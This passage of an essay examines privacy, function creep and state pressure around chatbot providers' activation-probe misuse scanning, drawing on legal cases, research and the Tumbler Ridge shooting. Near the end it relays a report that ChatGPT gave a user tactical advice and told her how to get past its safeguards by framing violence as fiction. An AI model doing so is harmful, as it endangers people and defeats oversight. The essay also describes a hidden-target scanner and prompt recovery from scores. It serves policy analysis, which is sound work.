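On Macnish's view, the farm worker loses no privacy if a probe scores his question and the system then deletes the score. That seems right, or at least any loss is very small, because the provider's computers had to process his words to answer him anyway. But Posner's conclusion holds only while the result is not shared or acted on, and misuse probes are meant to prompt action. If an employee reads the flagged conversation, she has accessed it in the ordinary sense. Even if she sees only "Chemical weapons, 0.93" beside the worker's name, she has received information about him that may be false.

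Posner's premise also fits current systems poorly. He was describing computers that searched for names, addresses and phone numbers. Even then, Müller (2007) argued in *Privacy Concerns in Data Mining* that machine access can't justify looking further into someone's data, because the analysis must come either from people or from machines that understand. He concluded that data mining should face the same legal limits as access by people. A linear probe doesn't understand anything, but in a cascade like Anthropic's the next step is a language model. It may not be sentient either, but it can summarise a conversation about as well as a human reviewer. A company whose software can do this can hardly claim to know nothing about the conversations it summarises.

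Macnish rejects the rival view that privacy is a form of control. Julie Inness, whom he considers its most thorough defender, describes privacy as a person's control over certain areas of her own life. A chatbot user exercises that control by choosing what to type, but he doesn't choose what a probe infers from it. A probe for health or politics therefore reveals something he never decided to share. So does a misuse score, although a provider has a stronger reason to want it.

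Republican political philosophers such as Philip Pettit would look at power instead. They hold that a person is dominated when someone else could interfere with them at will, even if that never happens. An unseen scan can therefore be objectionable if the provider is free to change what it targets, keep the scores or show conversations to staff without answering to anyone. On an ordinary chatbot, the provider could do most of this with the text alone, so activation scanning mainly adds speed and scale. This objection calls for limits on the provider, and it still applies when no person is involved in the scanning.

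People may also censor themselves, whether or not anyone is reading. The evidence comes mostly from studies of state surveillance. Jonathon Penney's 2016 study of Wikipedia found that views of terrorism-related articles dropped in June 2013, when Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance became news, and that the longer-term trend worsened as well. Reading an encyclopaedia is lawful, and few of those readers could have known whether anyone was watching them. Traffic figures make it hard to be sure of the cause, and being refused by a chatbot is less frightening than being watched by an intelligence agency. The participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study showed little sign of alarm, but the study wouldn't have included people who had already stopped using chatbots, or never started, because of surveillance.

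Chilling effects depend on what users believe, so a provider can't prevent them just by keeping humans out of the process. A toxicologist who worries that a question will go on her record may not ask it, even if the system would have deleted the score.

### Drug dogs and thermal cameras

American courts have faced a similar problem with drug-sniffing dogs. In *United States v. Place* (1983), the Supreme Court said that letting a trained dog sniff luggage in a public place isn't a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches. The sniff reveals only whether drugs are present and doesn't require opening the bag. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), an officer led a dog around a car during a speeding stop. The Court again found no search, because a sniff that reveals only contraband doesn't compromise any legitimate privacy interest.

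McGinnis and Molzberger (2014), in *A New Frontier*, a set of slides on surveillance law, similarly assume that nobody has a privacy interest in hiding a crime, and that analysis by machine affects privacy less than analysis by people, if at all. Although the Fourth Amendment mainly restrains the government, and special rules govern searches by private companies, the court cases on drug-sniffing dogs provide a useful moral test. A search that could reveal only wrongdoing would give innocent people little to complain about.

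A misuse score fails this test when its target includes lawful questions. Asking how sarin affects the nervous system, for example, is generally legal. Google's experimental cyber probe flagged harmless security questions far more often than ordinary coding prompts. A flag from such a probe may mean only that the user is a student, a chemist or someone who defends computer networks.

A closer comparison is the thermal camera in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001). Federal agents pointed one at a house to look for heat from lamps used to grow marijuana. The image was crude and showed no people, but the Court ruled that using the camera was a search. The camera could have revealed lawful details of home life, such as when somebody took a bath, and in *Caballes* the Court used this to distinguish it from a drug-sniffing dog. So a probe may intrude even if its output is only a number, because a crude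 measurement can still reveal something innocent.

By this test, Apple's abandoned phone scanner intrudes less than a misuse probe. It looked only for images that are illegal to possess, so a correct match was very close to a dog finding contraband. Hash matching makes mistakes, but so do dogs, and Justice David Souter objected in *Caballes* that the infallible dog is a legal fiction. Still, an accurate match would reveal only an illegal image, whereas a probe working exactly as intended could still flag a lawful question that its developers had decided was too dangerous to answer.

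A provider could reply that the score reveals very little and that refusing to explain something dangerous isn't a punishment. That is a good reply if the system uses the score once and then deletes it. It justifies the scan as a small intrusion with a useful purpose, which is a weaker claim than that the scan doesn't intrude at all.

### Keeping one score or the whole record

How much a scan could later reveal depends heavily on what the provider keeps. A score between 0 and 1, rounded to two decimal places, has 101 possible values and carries less than 7 bits of information. Specifying ten arbitrary tokens from OpenAI's vocabulary takes about 176 bits, so no future method could reliably reconstruct a conversation from one rounded score. A wrong score could still harm the user if it were linked to their name.

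An unrounded score for every token might reveal the text. Someone with the model and the probe could try SIPIT's approach, testing possible next tokens until one produced the recorded score. This is conjecture, and one number per token distinguishes candidates much less well than the thousands in an activation do. But limited numerical outputs can reveal some text. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) recovered natural prompts of up to 17 tokens from a model's logits, the raw scores it gives to possible next tokens. Its search algorithm produced no false positives and recovered exact prompts about four times as often as the best earlier method. Rounding the scores, or keeping only the highest one, would be a simple precaution.

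The sizes below are for a 1,000-token exchange with the larger gpt-oss model, at two bytes per activation and four per unrounded score. The user summary is the compressed form that Holmov and colleagues developed on other models. It reduces 4,096 activations to 128 numbers and keeps most of the information about the user that probes can extract.

| What the provider keeps | Approximate size | What someone could learn |
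|---|---|---|
| One rounded score | 1 byte | How closely the exchange resembled the detection target |
| A 128-number user summary | 256 bytes | The model's guesses about traits such as income, politics and mood |
| An unrounded score for every token | 4 kilobytes | Which passages raised the score, and perhaps some of the text |
| Activations from one layer | 6 megabytes | The text, for someone who has the model, and whatever future probes can detect |
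| Activations from all 36 layers | 207 megabytes | The same, with more material for future probes |

Cost alone makes it unlikely that a provider would keep all the activations. At 100 million exchanges a day, they would fill about 21 petabytes daily, and a provider that keeps the text can recompute them later. The user summaries would take up only 26 gigabytes a day. Even if a provider deleted every conversation and every full set of activations, as its customers might expect, it could still keep its guesses about each customer.

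## Function creep and the adding of detection targets

The third premise against client-side scanning is that whoever controls the scanner can change its targets without users noticing. Abelson and colleagues wrote that only policy decisions stop phone scanners from expanding beyond abuse images to other material that interests governments. The premise also applies to scanners that don't run on phones. A probe on a provider's server is probably easier to change unnoticed, since users don't have a copy of it.

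### When an extension becomes creep

People use "function creep" loosely, often for any new use of a system that they dislike. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative" change in what a data-processing system properly does, which makes the change open to dispute. The change must alter what the system is for without people recognising how much has changed. Tilburg University's *TILT seminar*, which summarises Koops's argument, likewise distinguishes creep from innovation by saying that creep is worrying partly because nobody has properly acknowledged that the change needs discussion.

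The AI Now Institute gives the example of a system that controls workers' access to company grounds. With hardly any change to the equipment, the employer might later use it to supervise staff, by tracking attendance or detecting whether workers are wearing face masks.

Adding a newly invented nerve agent to a probe that detects help with nerve agents is maintenance. Adding cyberattacks as a target is a much larger step, because a lot of lawful work resembles them. Adding users' political views would turn a safety system into a profiling system. A politics probe that the provider announced and defended in public wouldn't be function creep in Koops's sense, but it could still be wrong. Function creep can also happen without a new target, for instance if a provider that used flags only to block replies starts keeping them on users' accounts.

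### What a new target costs

A provider that already captures activations needs very little to add a target. If it runs several linear probes, it can stack their weights in a table $W$, with one row per target, and compute all the scores together:

$$p = \sigma(Wx + b)$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations for one token, $b$ has one bias per target, and $p$ has one score per target. A new target adds one row to $W$ and one number to $b$. For the larger gpt-oss model, that is 103,681 numbers, or about 200 kilobytes. The language model, the code that captures the activations and the existing probes stay the same. Users notice the change only if a flag leads to a refusal.

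Adding detection targets barely increases the computation needed. A hundred more linear probes, each using every layer of Gemma 3 27B, would add only about 0.1% to the model's own arithmetic, by the usual estimate of two operations per parameter.

Adding many targets to a cascade would mainly increase the computation needed for the second check. Anthropic's weapons probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a text classifier. If ten probes each sent that share independently, about 43% of traffic would need a second check. However, a provider could skip this check for a target whose flags only go into a log.

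Adding a hash to a list is even easier, and Abelson and colleagues suggest that a contested system might need daily updates, as spam filters do. But a hash finds only one picture and its close copies, while a probe covers a whole category, including conversations that haven't happened yet.

Text monitors vary in how easily they can be given a new target. A classifier trained for one target needs more training data and another round of training, while a general language model that follows a written policy may need only a new paragraph in the policy. Alfano and colleagues used the second kind for comparison, giving three language models the same cyber policy and asking each for a score from 0 to 100. Such a monitor is easier to redirect than a probe, but it costs much more to run, so somebody has to keep justifying the expense. Probes therefore make function creep more likely mainly because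 they cost so little to run.

### Labels and testing

Most of the work in adding a target is collecting labelled examples and finding where the probe makes mistakes. Alfano and colleagues found that their cyber probe was still improving at about a million labelled chunks, with no clear plateau. A decent first version needs far less data, but a provider that wants the best possible probe has to label a lot.

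Testing is difficult because a probe that works on one kind of conversation may fail on another. Kramár and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem for both probes and language-model classifiers. At the same thresholds, the cyber probe from Alfano and colleagues flagged 2.5% of harmless sessions from their synthetic data, 6.9% of those from deployment data and 19.3% of those from Gray Swan, a security testing company. The last figure comes from a small sample and is very uncertain, but a provider that had tested only on synthetic data would have badly underestimated how often the probe raises false alarms.

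Privacy rules can make it harder to add a detection target. According to Latent Space, a podcast about AI engineering, the Japanese internet company Rakuten checks for personal data token by token to avoid passing private information to other providers. Rakuten couldn't train on real customers' personal data, so it trained its detectors on synthetic examples and had to make them work on real text in English and Japanese.

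The work of adding a detection target slows function creep only a little, because language models now do much of it. Alfano and colleagues used one AI system to generate attacks and another to label the results by working through a fixed set of policy questions. Kramár and colleagues found better probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system that automatically writes and improves programs. A company with such tools can start on a new target by writing a policy and some example scenarios. Alfano and colleagues plan to extend their approach to biological weapons, though they note that each new category will need suitable data, a clear policy and its own evaluations.

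Newer methods could reduce the work further. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) recommends "prompted probing", which combines a written instruction about the task with a probe. It needs less labelled data than an ordinary probe, but more computation when it runs. *Activation Oracles* presents models that answer arbitrary questions about activations. Alfano and colleagues also want to build probes that users can direct with a written description instead of new training, which could let users add a target by writing one sentence. They call this an open research problem.

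A provider can also skip most of the testing. The probe would be worse, with more false positives, but nothing technical would stop the provider from running it. The need for labels and testing therefore slows a provider much less if it is willing to add targets with unreliable probes.

### A scanner with a hidden second target

A scanner can also have a target that its owner never mentions. In *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*, Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023) built an image scanner that looked for copies of known pictures and also secretly recognised one person's face. They imagined an attacker who supplies the hashing program to messaging companies, perhaps under a government mandate, and can see the images it flags.

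Modern perceptual hashes come from trained neural networks, so the researchers could train one network for both jobs. They minimised a weighted sum of two errors:

$$L = (1 - w)\,L_{\text{copy}} + w\,L_{\text{face}}$$

The first term rewards the network for giving edited copies of a picture similar hashes. The second does the same for all photos of the chosen person, even otherwise unrelated ones. The weight $w$ sets the balance between the two terms. The researchers also trained the network to give dissimilar hashes to different photos of anyone else, to keep it from becoming a general face recogniser, which an auditor might notice.

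They repeated this for ten target people, using 100 training photos of each. The typical network recognised 67.2% of new photos of its target, compared with 1.2% for networks without the hidden purpose. It was almost as good at finding copied images, scoring 59.2 instead of 59.4 on a standard measure. Only about half of the photos it matched to the target showed that person, so it would also have flagged many other people. A single network trained to find all ten people still recognised 51.3% of their new photos.

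The attacker also has to get the target's hash onto the list. Jain and colleagues showed that one hash, averaged from the person's photos, worked almost as well as all 100. They then slightly altered an unrelated picture until it produced that hash, using photos of dogs to demonstrate the method. A real attacker would use an illegal image, which an auditor would expect to find on the list.

The rate of false matches wouldn't have revealed the hidden target. With a list of a million images, the ordinary scanner wrongly flagged about 2,870 pictures per million and the dual-purpose scanner about 2,770. Jain and colleagues don't claim that the hidden target is undetectable. An auditor with photos of the right person would find it easily, but would have to know whom to look for.

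Much of this could apply to probes, which are also trained classifiers. Someone who controlled the labels could mark conversations about a particular dissident as harmful, and the probe might still do well on every ordinary test for cyberattacks. This is an inference, because Jain and colleagues tested images. An unrelated target would also be harder to hide in a linear probe than in their network, which can learn far more complicated patterns.

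A provider usually doesn't need to hide a second target inside its probe. Jain and colleagues' attacker must hide one because other companies install the program and auditors may examine it. A provider that builds its own probe and runs it on its own servers can run a second probe without telling anyone. Hiding a target makes more sense when an outsider supplies the probe or its training data, or when the provider has to show the probe to an auditor.

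### What providers have announced

Anthropic extended its use of probes from weapons to cyberattacks within about a month. It presented the weapons probe in January 2026 and released a new Claude Opus model with probes for cyber misuse in early February. The consequences of a flag also grew. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was expanding its enforcement, including the ability to block traffic it identified as malicious.

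Anthropic's new detection target was probably not function creep by Koops's definition, because the company announced the change and admitted its main drawback. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) quotes the company's warning that the change would "create friction for legitimate research and some defensive work". Anthropic offered to work with security researchers on the problems, but it had already decided to add the target.

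OpenAI's announcements cover more than misuse. Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, discuss its measures for conversations about self-harm and its plans to predict users' ages. Based on OpenAI's figures, they estimate that ChatGPT has more than a million suicide-related conversations a week. OpenAI almost certainly had to sort conversations automatically to produce those figures. They call OpenAI's approach world-leading in dealing with unhealthy relationships with chatbots, but weak on accountability and transparency.

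The main public announcements are these:

| Announced | Provider | Detection target | Kind of classifier | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Anthropic | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Text classifiers | Anthropic |
| 2025 | OpenAI | Self-harm | Undisclosed | Fraser and colleagues |
| 2025 | OpenAI | Users' age | Undisclosed | Fraser and colleagues |
| Late 2025 | OpenAI | Threats to life and plans to harm others (planned) | Undisclosed | OpenAI's post on its privacy plans |
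| January 2026 | Anthropic | The same weapons as in 2025 | Probe, then probe and text classifier together | Anthropic |
| January 2026 | Google | Cyberattacks | Probes | Kramár and colleagues |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Cyber misuse | Probes | Fortune |
| 2026 | OpenAI | "Unsafe answers" | Activation classifiers | System card for GPT-5.6 |
| November 2026 | Reflection AI | Cyber misuse | Probe | Alfano and colleagues |

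Most of these targets involve serious harm, and the probes among them stay fairly close to preventing dangerous misuse. Age is different because it is a fact about the user, not something the user is trying to do. A provider may need to know it to protect children, but a system that estimates every user's age serves a new purpose. Self-harm detection also produces sensitive health information about people who have done nothing wrong. Both changes deserve the public discussion that Koops has in mind, whether or not the classifiers use activations.

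Detecting attempts to copy a model would be another borderline case. A competitor can send a chatbot huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. A provider has a commercial reason to stop this, but it could also cite safety. *AI safety at the frontier* reports research in which training openly available models on harmless answers from safeguarded models recovered up to 71% of the gap in harmful capabilities. If a provider used the equipment that runs its weapons probes to look for copying, it could call this more safety work, even if it mainly wanted to protect its business.

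The table can't include targets that nobody has announced, so it is poor evidence that there are none. Announcements can also come late. Anthropic's probe had been scoring live Claude traffic for a month before the company published the paper about it, although the public already knew that Anthropic checked conversations for help with weapons.

### How slippery the slope is

A slippery-slope argument is weak if it doesn't explain how the first decision would lead to the one people fear. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, Volokh (2003) tries to identify the ways a decision you might like can make other people more likely to later make one you oppose. The mechanism most relevant to probes is that the first decision can make the second cheaper.

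Volokh's example is police cameras on street lamps. Suppose 20% of voters want no cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition or permanent archives, and 60% want cameras with both. Suppose also that 30% of the people in each of the two groups that want cameras think the system costs too much. A proposal for the full system fails with 42% of the vote, but a proposal for basic cameras passes with 56%. Once the city has paid for the cameras, cost is no longer an objection, and face recognition and archiving pass with 60%. The voters who wanted only basic cameras helped create the system they liked least, although nobody's opinion of surveillance changed.

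In the corresponding argument about probes, a provider builds activation scanning to stop weapons misuse. That work gives staff experience and pays for the code that captures activations, so the next target is cheap to add. Managers then accept a target they would otherwise have rejected as too expensive. Eventually the provider scans for things that supporters of the weapons probe would never have agreed to.

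The argument is right that probes make it cheap to add detection targets. It is also plausible that cheap targets would be accepted, because a manager could no longer avoid discussing privacy by rejecting a minor target as too expensive. The last step is weaker, because somebody still has to want the objectionable target. Abelson and colleagues suggest that copyright owners might sue to make companies block allegedly infringing material. Advertisers might want information about users' interests, and governments might make their own demands.

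Providers can reply that they publish their policies and can decline to go further. Publishing a policy offers some protection, because breaking a public promise can be embarrassing and may have legal consequences. But as Volokh points out in answer to the general claim that if we can stop now, we can stop later, the people deciding later may be a different "we". A company's policies can change when its managers or owners do.

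Providers have a strong commercial reason to limit the number of targets that block replies, because each one adds refusals and customers may leave a chatbot that rejects innocent questions. Anthropic's final weapons system refused 0.05% of queries. Ten targets with that refusal rate, each affecting different queries, would together refuse about 0.5%. That is more than the 0.38% refused by Anthropic's original classifiers, a rate the company treated as a drawback worth fixing.

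Commercial pressure doesn't limit new detection targets when flags block nothing. If a probe quietly records which users seem to be minors, or which ones might be working for a competitor, customers get no refusals to complain about. Commercial pressure therefore does least to prevent the targets that would be most objectionable on privacy grounds.

Providers can also set a separate threshold for each target, so adding a probe needn't make the weapons probe more sensitive. The new probe can start with a threshold so high that it flags almost nobody. Separate thresholds protect users from some errors, but they don't limit the number of targets. They could even make creep easier, because a provider could add a target that almost nobody notices and then gradually lower its threshold. Volokh describes a similar mechanism, in which people reasonably ignore each small change until the changes add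 up to a large one.

Volokh doesn't think slippery-slope risks should always rule out a first step, since societies accept some searches and restrictions despite them. That seems right for weapons probes too. The risk of expansion looks fairly low for targets that lead to refusals and much higher for targets that only produce records.

### Limits that could bind

Volokh argues that firm limits can make a modest first step easier to accept. Some people would support gun registration if they were sure it wouldn't lead to confiscation, and a constitutional right to own guns could give them that assurance. A provider that wants the public to accept scanning of model activations for weapons-related misuse has a similar reason to restrict what it can do later.

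Providers could keep a public register of detection targets. Each entry could give the target, the date the provider added it, the kind of classifier, what happens after a flag and how long the provider keeps the score. Except in emergencies, providers could publish each entry some weeks before the probe starts, so that people have time to object. The register would make new targets visible, which would address the "imperceptibly" in Koops's definition.

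Providers might worry that a register of detection targets would help attackers. This worry justifies keeping the weights and exact thresholds secret, but not the categories, since the leading providers have already said publicly that they look for help with weapons and cyberattacks. Vague entries are a greater danger, because one that said only "unsafe answers" could cover nearly anything. The register would therefore need definitions specific enough that adding a target would require a new entry. Outsiders would also need some proof that the register was complete.

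A purpose limit can forbid changes that a register would only reveal. A business customer could insist on a contract that lets the provider run probes only for listed targets. Ordinary users have less bargaining power and usually accept terms that the provider can later rewrite, so they would need a legal limit. The EU's exemption for scanning messages is a useful model because it permits scanning for one purpose and expires in April 2028. Supporters have to make their case again to keep it, and the previous exemption lapsed when negotiations failed in 2026.

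A company or legislature can weaken a purpose limit by defining the purpose too broadly. "Safety" could cover weapons, self-harm, age and political extremism. For Abelson and colleagues, a basic question is whether anyone can enforce purpose limits on a scanner at all. Engineering can help a little. Volokh mentions that a government could deliberately buy cameras that don't work with face-recognition technology. Similarly, a provider could run its probes inside an enclave, where attestation would show that somebody had added a classifier, though not what it detects.

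Deleting unused scores would stop a provider from finding new uses for old results. In Volokh's example, moderate voters accept street cameras partly because the police recycle the tapes every day. Storage costs won't force providers to delete scores, because at one byte per score, a service with 100 million exchanges a day would need only 100 megabytes a day for each target.

Deleting activations achieves little if the provider keeps the conversations, because it can recompute the activations and run a new probe on messages users sent years before anyone had thought of the new target. An effective rule would have to make the provider delete the conversations too, or forbid it from running new probes on old ones.

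## State pressure to detect, report and hand over

The fourth premise in the case against client-side scanning is that once a scanner exists, states will demand new targets for it. A state can order a chatbot provider to search for something, to report what it finds, or to hand over records it already holds. It can also press the company without a legal order. Activation scanning affects orders to search the most, because the provider can no longer say that it is unable to comply.

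### What a provider can say to each demand

Chatbot providers could never say that searching conversations was impossible, since they hold the readable text of most of them. But they could say that checking every exchange as it happened would be too slow and expensive. That was a reasonable argument when scanning meant running a separate text classifier on everything. It is much harder to make when a cheap probe already runs on all traffic and the company can easily add another target. The provider can still refuse, but it needs a legal right or public support to do so.

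Yahoo's email service is probably the closest precedent. Reuters reported in 2016 that Yahoo had searched all its users' incoming email on behalf of American intelligence the year before. According to the *New York Times*, a secret court order required the company to look for a digital signature linked to a state-sponsored terrorist group, and Yahoo complied by adapting a system it already used to catch spam and child abuse images. Yahoo might have built a new system if it hadn't already had one, so this one case doesn't prove much. Still, it fits the premise, since a government order led a company to adapt an existing scanning system to a new purpose, and the scanning happened on the company's servers rather than on users' phones.

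A duty to report depends on scanning because a provider can only report what someone has noticed. At the 0.05% rate of Anthropic's weapons cascade, a service with 100 million exchanges a day would produce about 18 million flags a year. If a law required providers to report every flag, one company scanning for one target could produce more than half as many reports as NCMEC, the American clearing house for child abuse reports, received in 2022.

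Scanning makes the least difference to demands for records. Police who are investigating a suspect want the text of the conversations, which the provider usually has already. Probes are also poorly suited to searching old chats, because the provider would have to run every conversation through the language model again to score it for a new target. For Gemma 3 27B, that takes about 54 billion operations per token, and a small text classifier would need less computation. Scanning matters more if the provider has kept its scores or flags, because police could then ask for a list of everyone who had set off the probe.

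| Demand | What activation scanning changes | What the provider can still say |
|---|---|---|
| Search for a target | Removes most of the cost and difficulty | The law doesn't require it, or forbids it |
| Report what you find | Gives the provider more to report | A flag isn't evidence of a crime |
| Hand over records | Little, unless the provider keeps scores or flags | Get a warrant, or we deleted them |
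| Informal pressure | Lets officials ask for a lower threshold instead of a new system | No, at a political price |

### American law: a duty to report, but not to search

US law (18 U.S.C. § 2258A) requires a company that detects child sexual abuse material on its service to report it to NCMEC, but does not require the company to look for it. De Mello Barreto (2025) explains in *Balancing Safety and Privacy* that the legal reason for this gap is the private search doctrine.

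The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, so if a company searches its customers' files for its own reasons and passes what it finds to the government, no government search has taken place. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), employees of a courier firm opened a damaged parcel, found bags of white powder and called federal agents. The Supreme Court held that the agents needed no warrant to look at what the employees had already seen.

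A company no longer counts as a private party if the government sufficiently encourages or takes part in its search. Appeals courts have upheld section 2258A because it lets the company decide whether to search. In *United States v. Rosenow*, which de Mello Barreto quotes, the Ninth Circuit wrote that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching", since providers are "free to choose not to search their users' data".

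By the same reasoning, a law that ordered providers to run weapons probes could make every score a government search of a person nobody suspected, and defendants would ask courts to exclude the evidence. Strong encouragement might have the same effect. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated drug and alcohol tests by private railways as government searches, even where federal rules only permitted the tests, because the government had made plain that it wanted the tests done and the results shared with it. The Court still upheld the tests because of the danger of train accidents, and a government defending a mandatory weapons probe would surely cite that part of the decision.

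The doctrine also limits how far the police can look. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's filter had matched one of four images attached to an email. AOL sent the email to NCMEC, where an analyst opened it and viewed all four. The Tenth Circuit held that NCMEC counted as part of the government and had searched further than AOL. Appeals courts have since disagreed about whether the police may open even the matching image without a warrant if no employee of the company has looked at it.

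A referral based only on a probe would be weaker still. A hash match identifies a known picture, so an officer who opens the file learns little more, but an officer can't tell from a probe score of 0.93 what the user wrote. A provider that wants its referrals to hold up in court therefore has a reason to make an employee read each conversation before referring it. The employee might catch mistakes that would harm innocent users, but more strangers would read private chats.

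The Electronic Communications Privacy Act lets providers disclose a conversation to the police without a warrant if they reasonably believe that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. De Mello Barreto points out that providers have no clear obligation to do so. Providers therefore largely decide for themselves whether to report threats of violence.

### Warrants for everyone who typed a prompt

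A "reverse-prompt warrant" asks a chatbot provider to identify anyone who entered particular words, whereas an ordinary warrant starts with a suspect. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, the legal scholar Christakis (2026) calls it the new frontier in state demands for chatbot data. Police investigating an insecticide poisoning, for example, might ask for every user who had recently asked a chatbot about that chemical. Those users would include a farm worker who had asked because he was worried about his tremor.

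Police have used similar warrants to seek search engines' records of everyone who typed a certain phrase, and companies' location records of everyone near a certain place. The second kind, called a geofence warrant, reached the Supreme Court in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police had no suspect in a 2019 bank robbery in Virginia, so they got a warrant requiring Google to search its users' location histories for phones near the bank around the time of the robbery. Christakis cites the case as a sign that reverse-prompt warrants are close.

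*Chatrie* concerns location records, so it can't settle by itself how courts should treat prompts. Supreme Court decisions from the 1970s give people little protection for information they voluntarily share with a company, such as bank records, and users choose to send their prompts. More recent decisions favour privacy. A federal appeals court gave stronger protection to stored emails in 2010, in a later round of the *Warshak* litigation, and the Supreme Court protected records of a phone's movements in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018).

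De Mello Barreto applies three factors from *Carpenter* to chatbots. Conversations are deeply revealing, and the services reach a huge number of people. The third factor, whether the collection is "inescapable and automatic", is the weakest for chatbots because users type their questions deliberately. That reasoning may hold for prompts, but it applies less to a probe's score, which users don't choose to produce and can avoid only by not using the service. If the police demanded scores rather than text, the case for protection might be stronger on this factor, even though a score reveals much less.

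Probes could also make reverse warrants broader. A probe is meant to catch a whole category in any wording, while a phrase search misses anyone who worded the question differently. If a provider stored its probe scores, it could answer an order for "everyone above 0.9 for chemical weapons in March" with one database query. The results would include chemists and students as well as people who pose a threat.

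EFF argues that the government should need a warrant for any chat log and that bulk orders often fail the Constitution's requirement to describe what the police are looking for. It wants AI companies to fight bulk orders in court, warn users before complying with a demand so they can object, and regularly publish the number of demands they receive, with bulk orders listed separately. It also wants companies to reduce how much data the police could reach. According to EFF, Google complied with geofence warrants for years before making it technically difficult, if not impossible, to answer them.

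### A bank secrecy law for chatbots

De Mello Barreto worries that someone banned by one provider for trying to design a virus can move to another that knows nothing about the first attempt. He therefore considers a central reporting system. A Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required AI developers to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours, but the governor vetoed it. De Mello Barreto acknowledges that a company required to report whatever it finds may decide not to look for misuse.

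In response, he suggests considering a duty to keep records, modelled on the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which required banks to record their customers' identities and transactions and to report transactions above set amounts. The Supreme Court upheld the Act in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). The government still needed legal process to obtain the records, the rules covered specific kinds of transaction, and the records were clearly connected to law enforcement.

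An AI version would cover only catastrophic misuse, such as biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. De Mello Barreto accepts that chats are more intimate than bank records and may need stronger protection. He suggests that automated systems could scan only for defined indicators, and that the law could ban bulk transfers of unflagged conversations and make companies delete the data after a fixed period unless a warrant required them to keep it. The police could not use the data for other purposes, even if they came across other crimes. Independent boards would watch for scope creep, and users could sue over improper access. He argues that such a law might protect users better than the present system, in which companies interpret the rules for themselves and may give governments more data than they have to.

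These safeguards are stronger than anything providers have publicly committed to for probes. The comparison with banks is less convincing. A bank must report a cash transaction above $10,000, an amount anyone can check, but whether a chat "exceeds" a weapons threshold depends on examples a company labelled and a cut-off it chose. The private search doctrine would also no longer protect a scan if it were compulsory, so the government would have to defend the scan itself as reasonable. De Mello Barreto accepts that blanket monitoring could be constitutionally suspect.

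He and EFF both want legal process before the government sees a conversation, but they differ on whether the record should exist. EFF believes that if a company stores a lot of data, the police and private litigants will eventually demand it. Keeping less data is clearly the safer way to limit state pressure, because no court can make a company hand over what it has deleted. But it doesn't help a provider decide what to do when it notices someone who may be planning to kill people.

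### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia. According to a letter from the company's vice-president of global policy to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026), human reviewers considered whether the account had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but didn't refer it, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence.

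On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, shot her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed an educational assistant and five pupils at her former school in Tumbler Ridge before killing herself. After the police released her name, OpenAI found that she had opened a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

O'Leary didn't specify whether the system that flagged her works on text or activations. This makes little difference to the decision that people have criticised most, because the system did bring the account to a human reviewer and the dispute is over what people did next. Osman (2026), in *AI minister summons OpenAI safety team to Ottawa after Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, credits the *Wall Street Journal* with first reporting that employees had considered alerting the Canadian police.

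#### Pressure without a law

Government ministers met OpenAI on 24 February, two weeks after the shooting. They wanted new ways for the company to alert the police, and Osman (2026) reported that they would consider changing the law if OpenAI didn't provide them. Two days later O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would set up a direct contact for Canadian police, as the ministers had asked, and would periodically reassess the thresholds of its automated systems for detecting violence. She also described looser criteria for referral, under which a user need not have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Under those criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June. She wrote that the company had started on these changes months earlier, so the ministers' pressure doesn't fully explain them.

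In March the AI minister, Evan Solomon, went further and asked OpenAI to reassess whether to refer each message it had flagged in the past year to the national police, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). Solomon said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told him this was already under way (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

This request to search a year of private conversations for people to report came without a statute, a warrant or a judge. It was possible because OpenAI had kept its flags. The ministers could also ask for changes to the referral threshold and receive a promise to review the detection thresholds. Changing either can expose more users without altering what the system officially looks for. Abelson and colleagues warned mainly about new detection targets, but governments may find thresholds easier to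 influence because changes to them attract much less notice.

None of this makes the ministers' request unreasonable, since eight people had died and OpenAI itself concluded that its old criteria were no longer adequate. But informal pressure leaves users with no order to challenge. They often have no way of knowing about it either, though in this case the public found out because the ministers wanted it to.

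#### The lawsuits and the September reports

DW reported that the family of a seriously injured girl sued OpenAI for negligence. Families of the dead filed wrongful-death suits in April. On 2 September, teachers, students and a principal who had been at the school filed further suits, alleging that OpenAI made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026).

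The province of British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on 21 September. Its central allegation is that members of OpenAI's safety team recommended contacting the police, and that Altman and other leaders overruled them, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which relays reporting by the *Guardian*. No court has tested this claim. The province wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

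Days later *Mother Jones* published what it said were details of Van Rootselaar's chats, without disclosing its sources. According to The Canadian Press' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026), the magazine reported that ChatGPT had given her tactical advice and told her how to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. OpenAI didn't respond to requests for comment. If the report is accurate, detection was part of the failure after all, at least on the second account.

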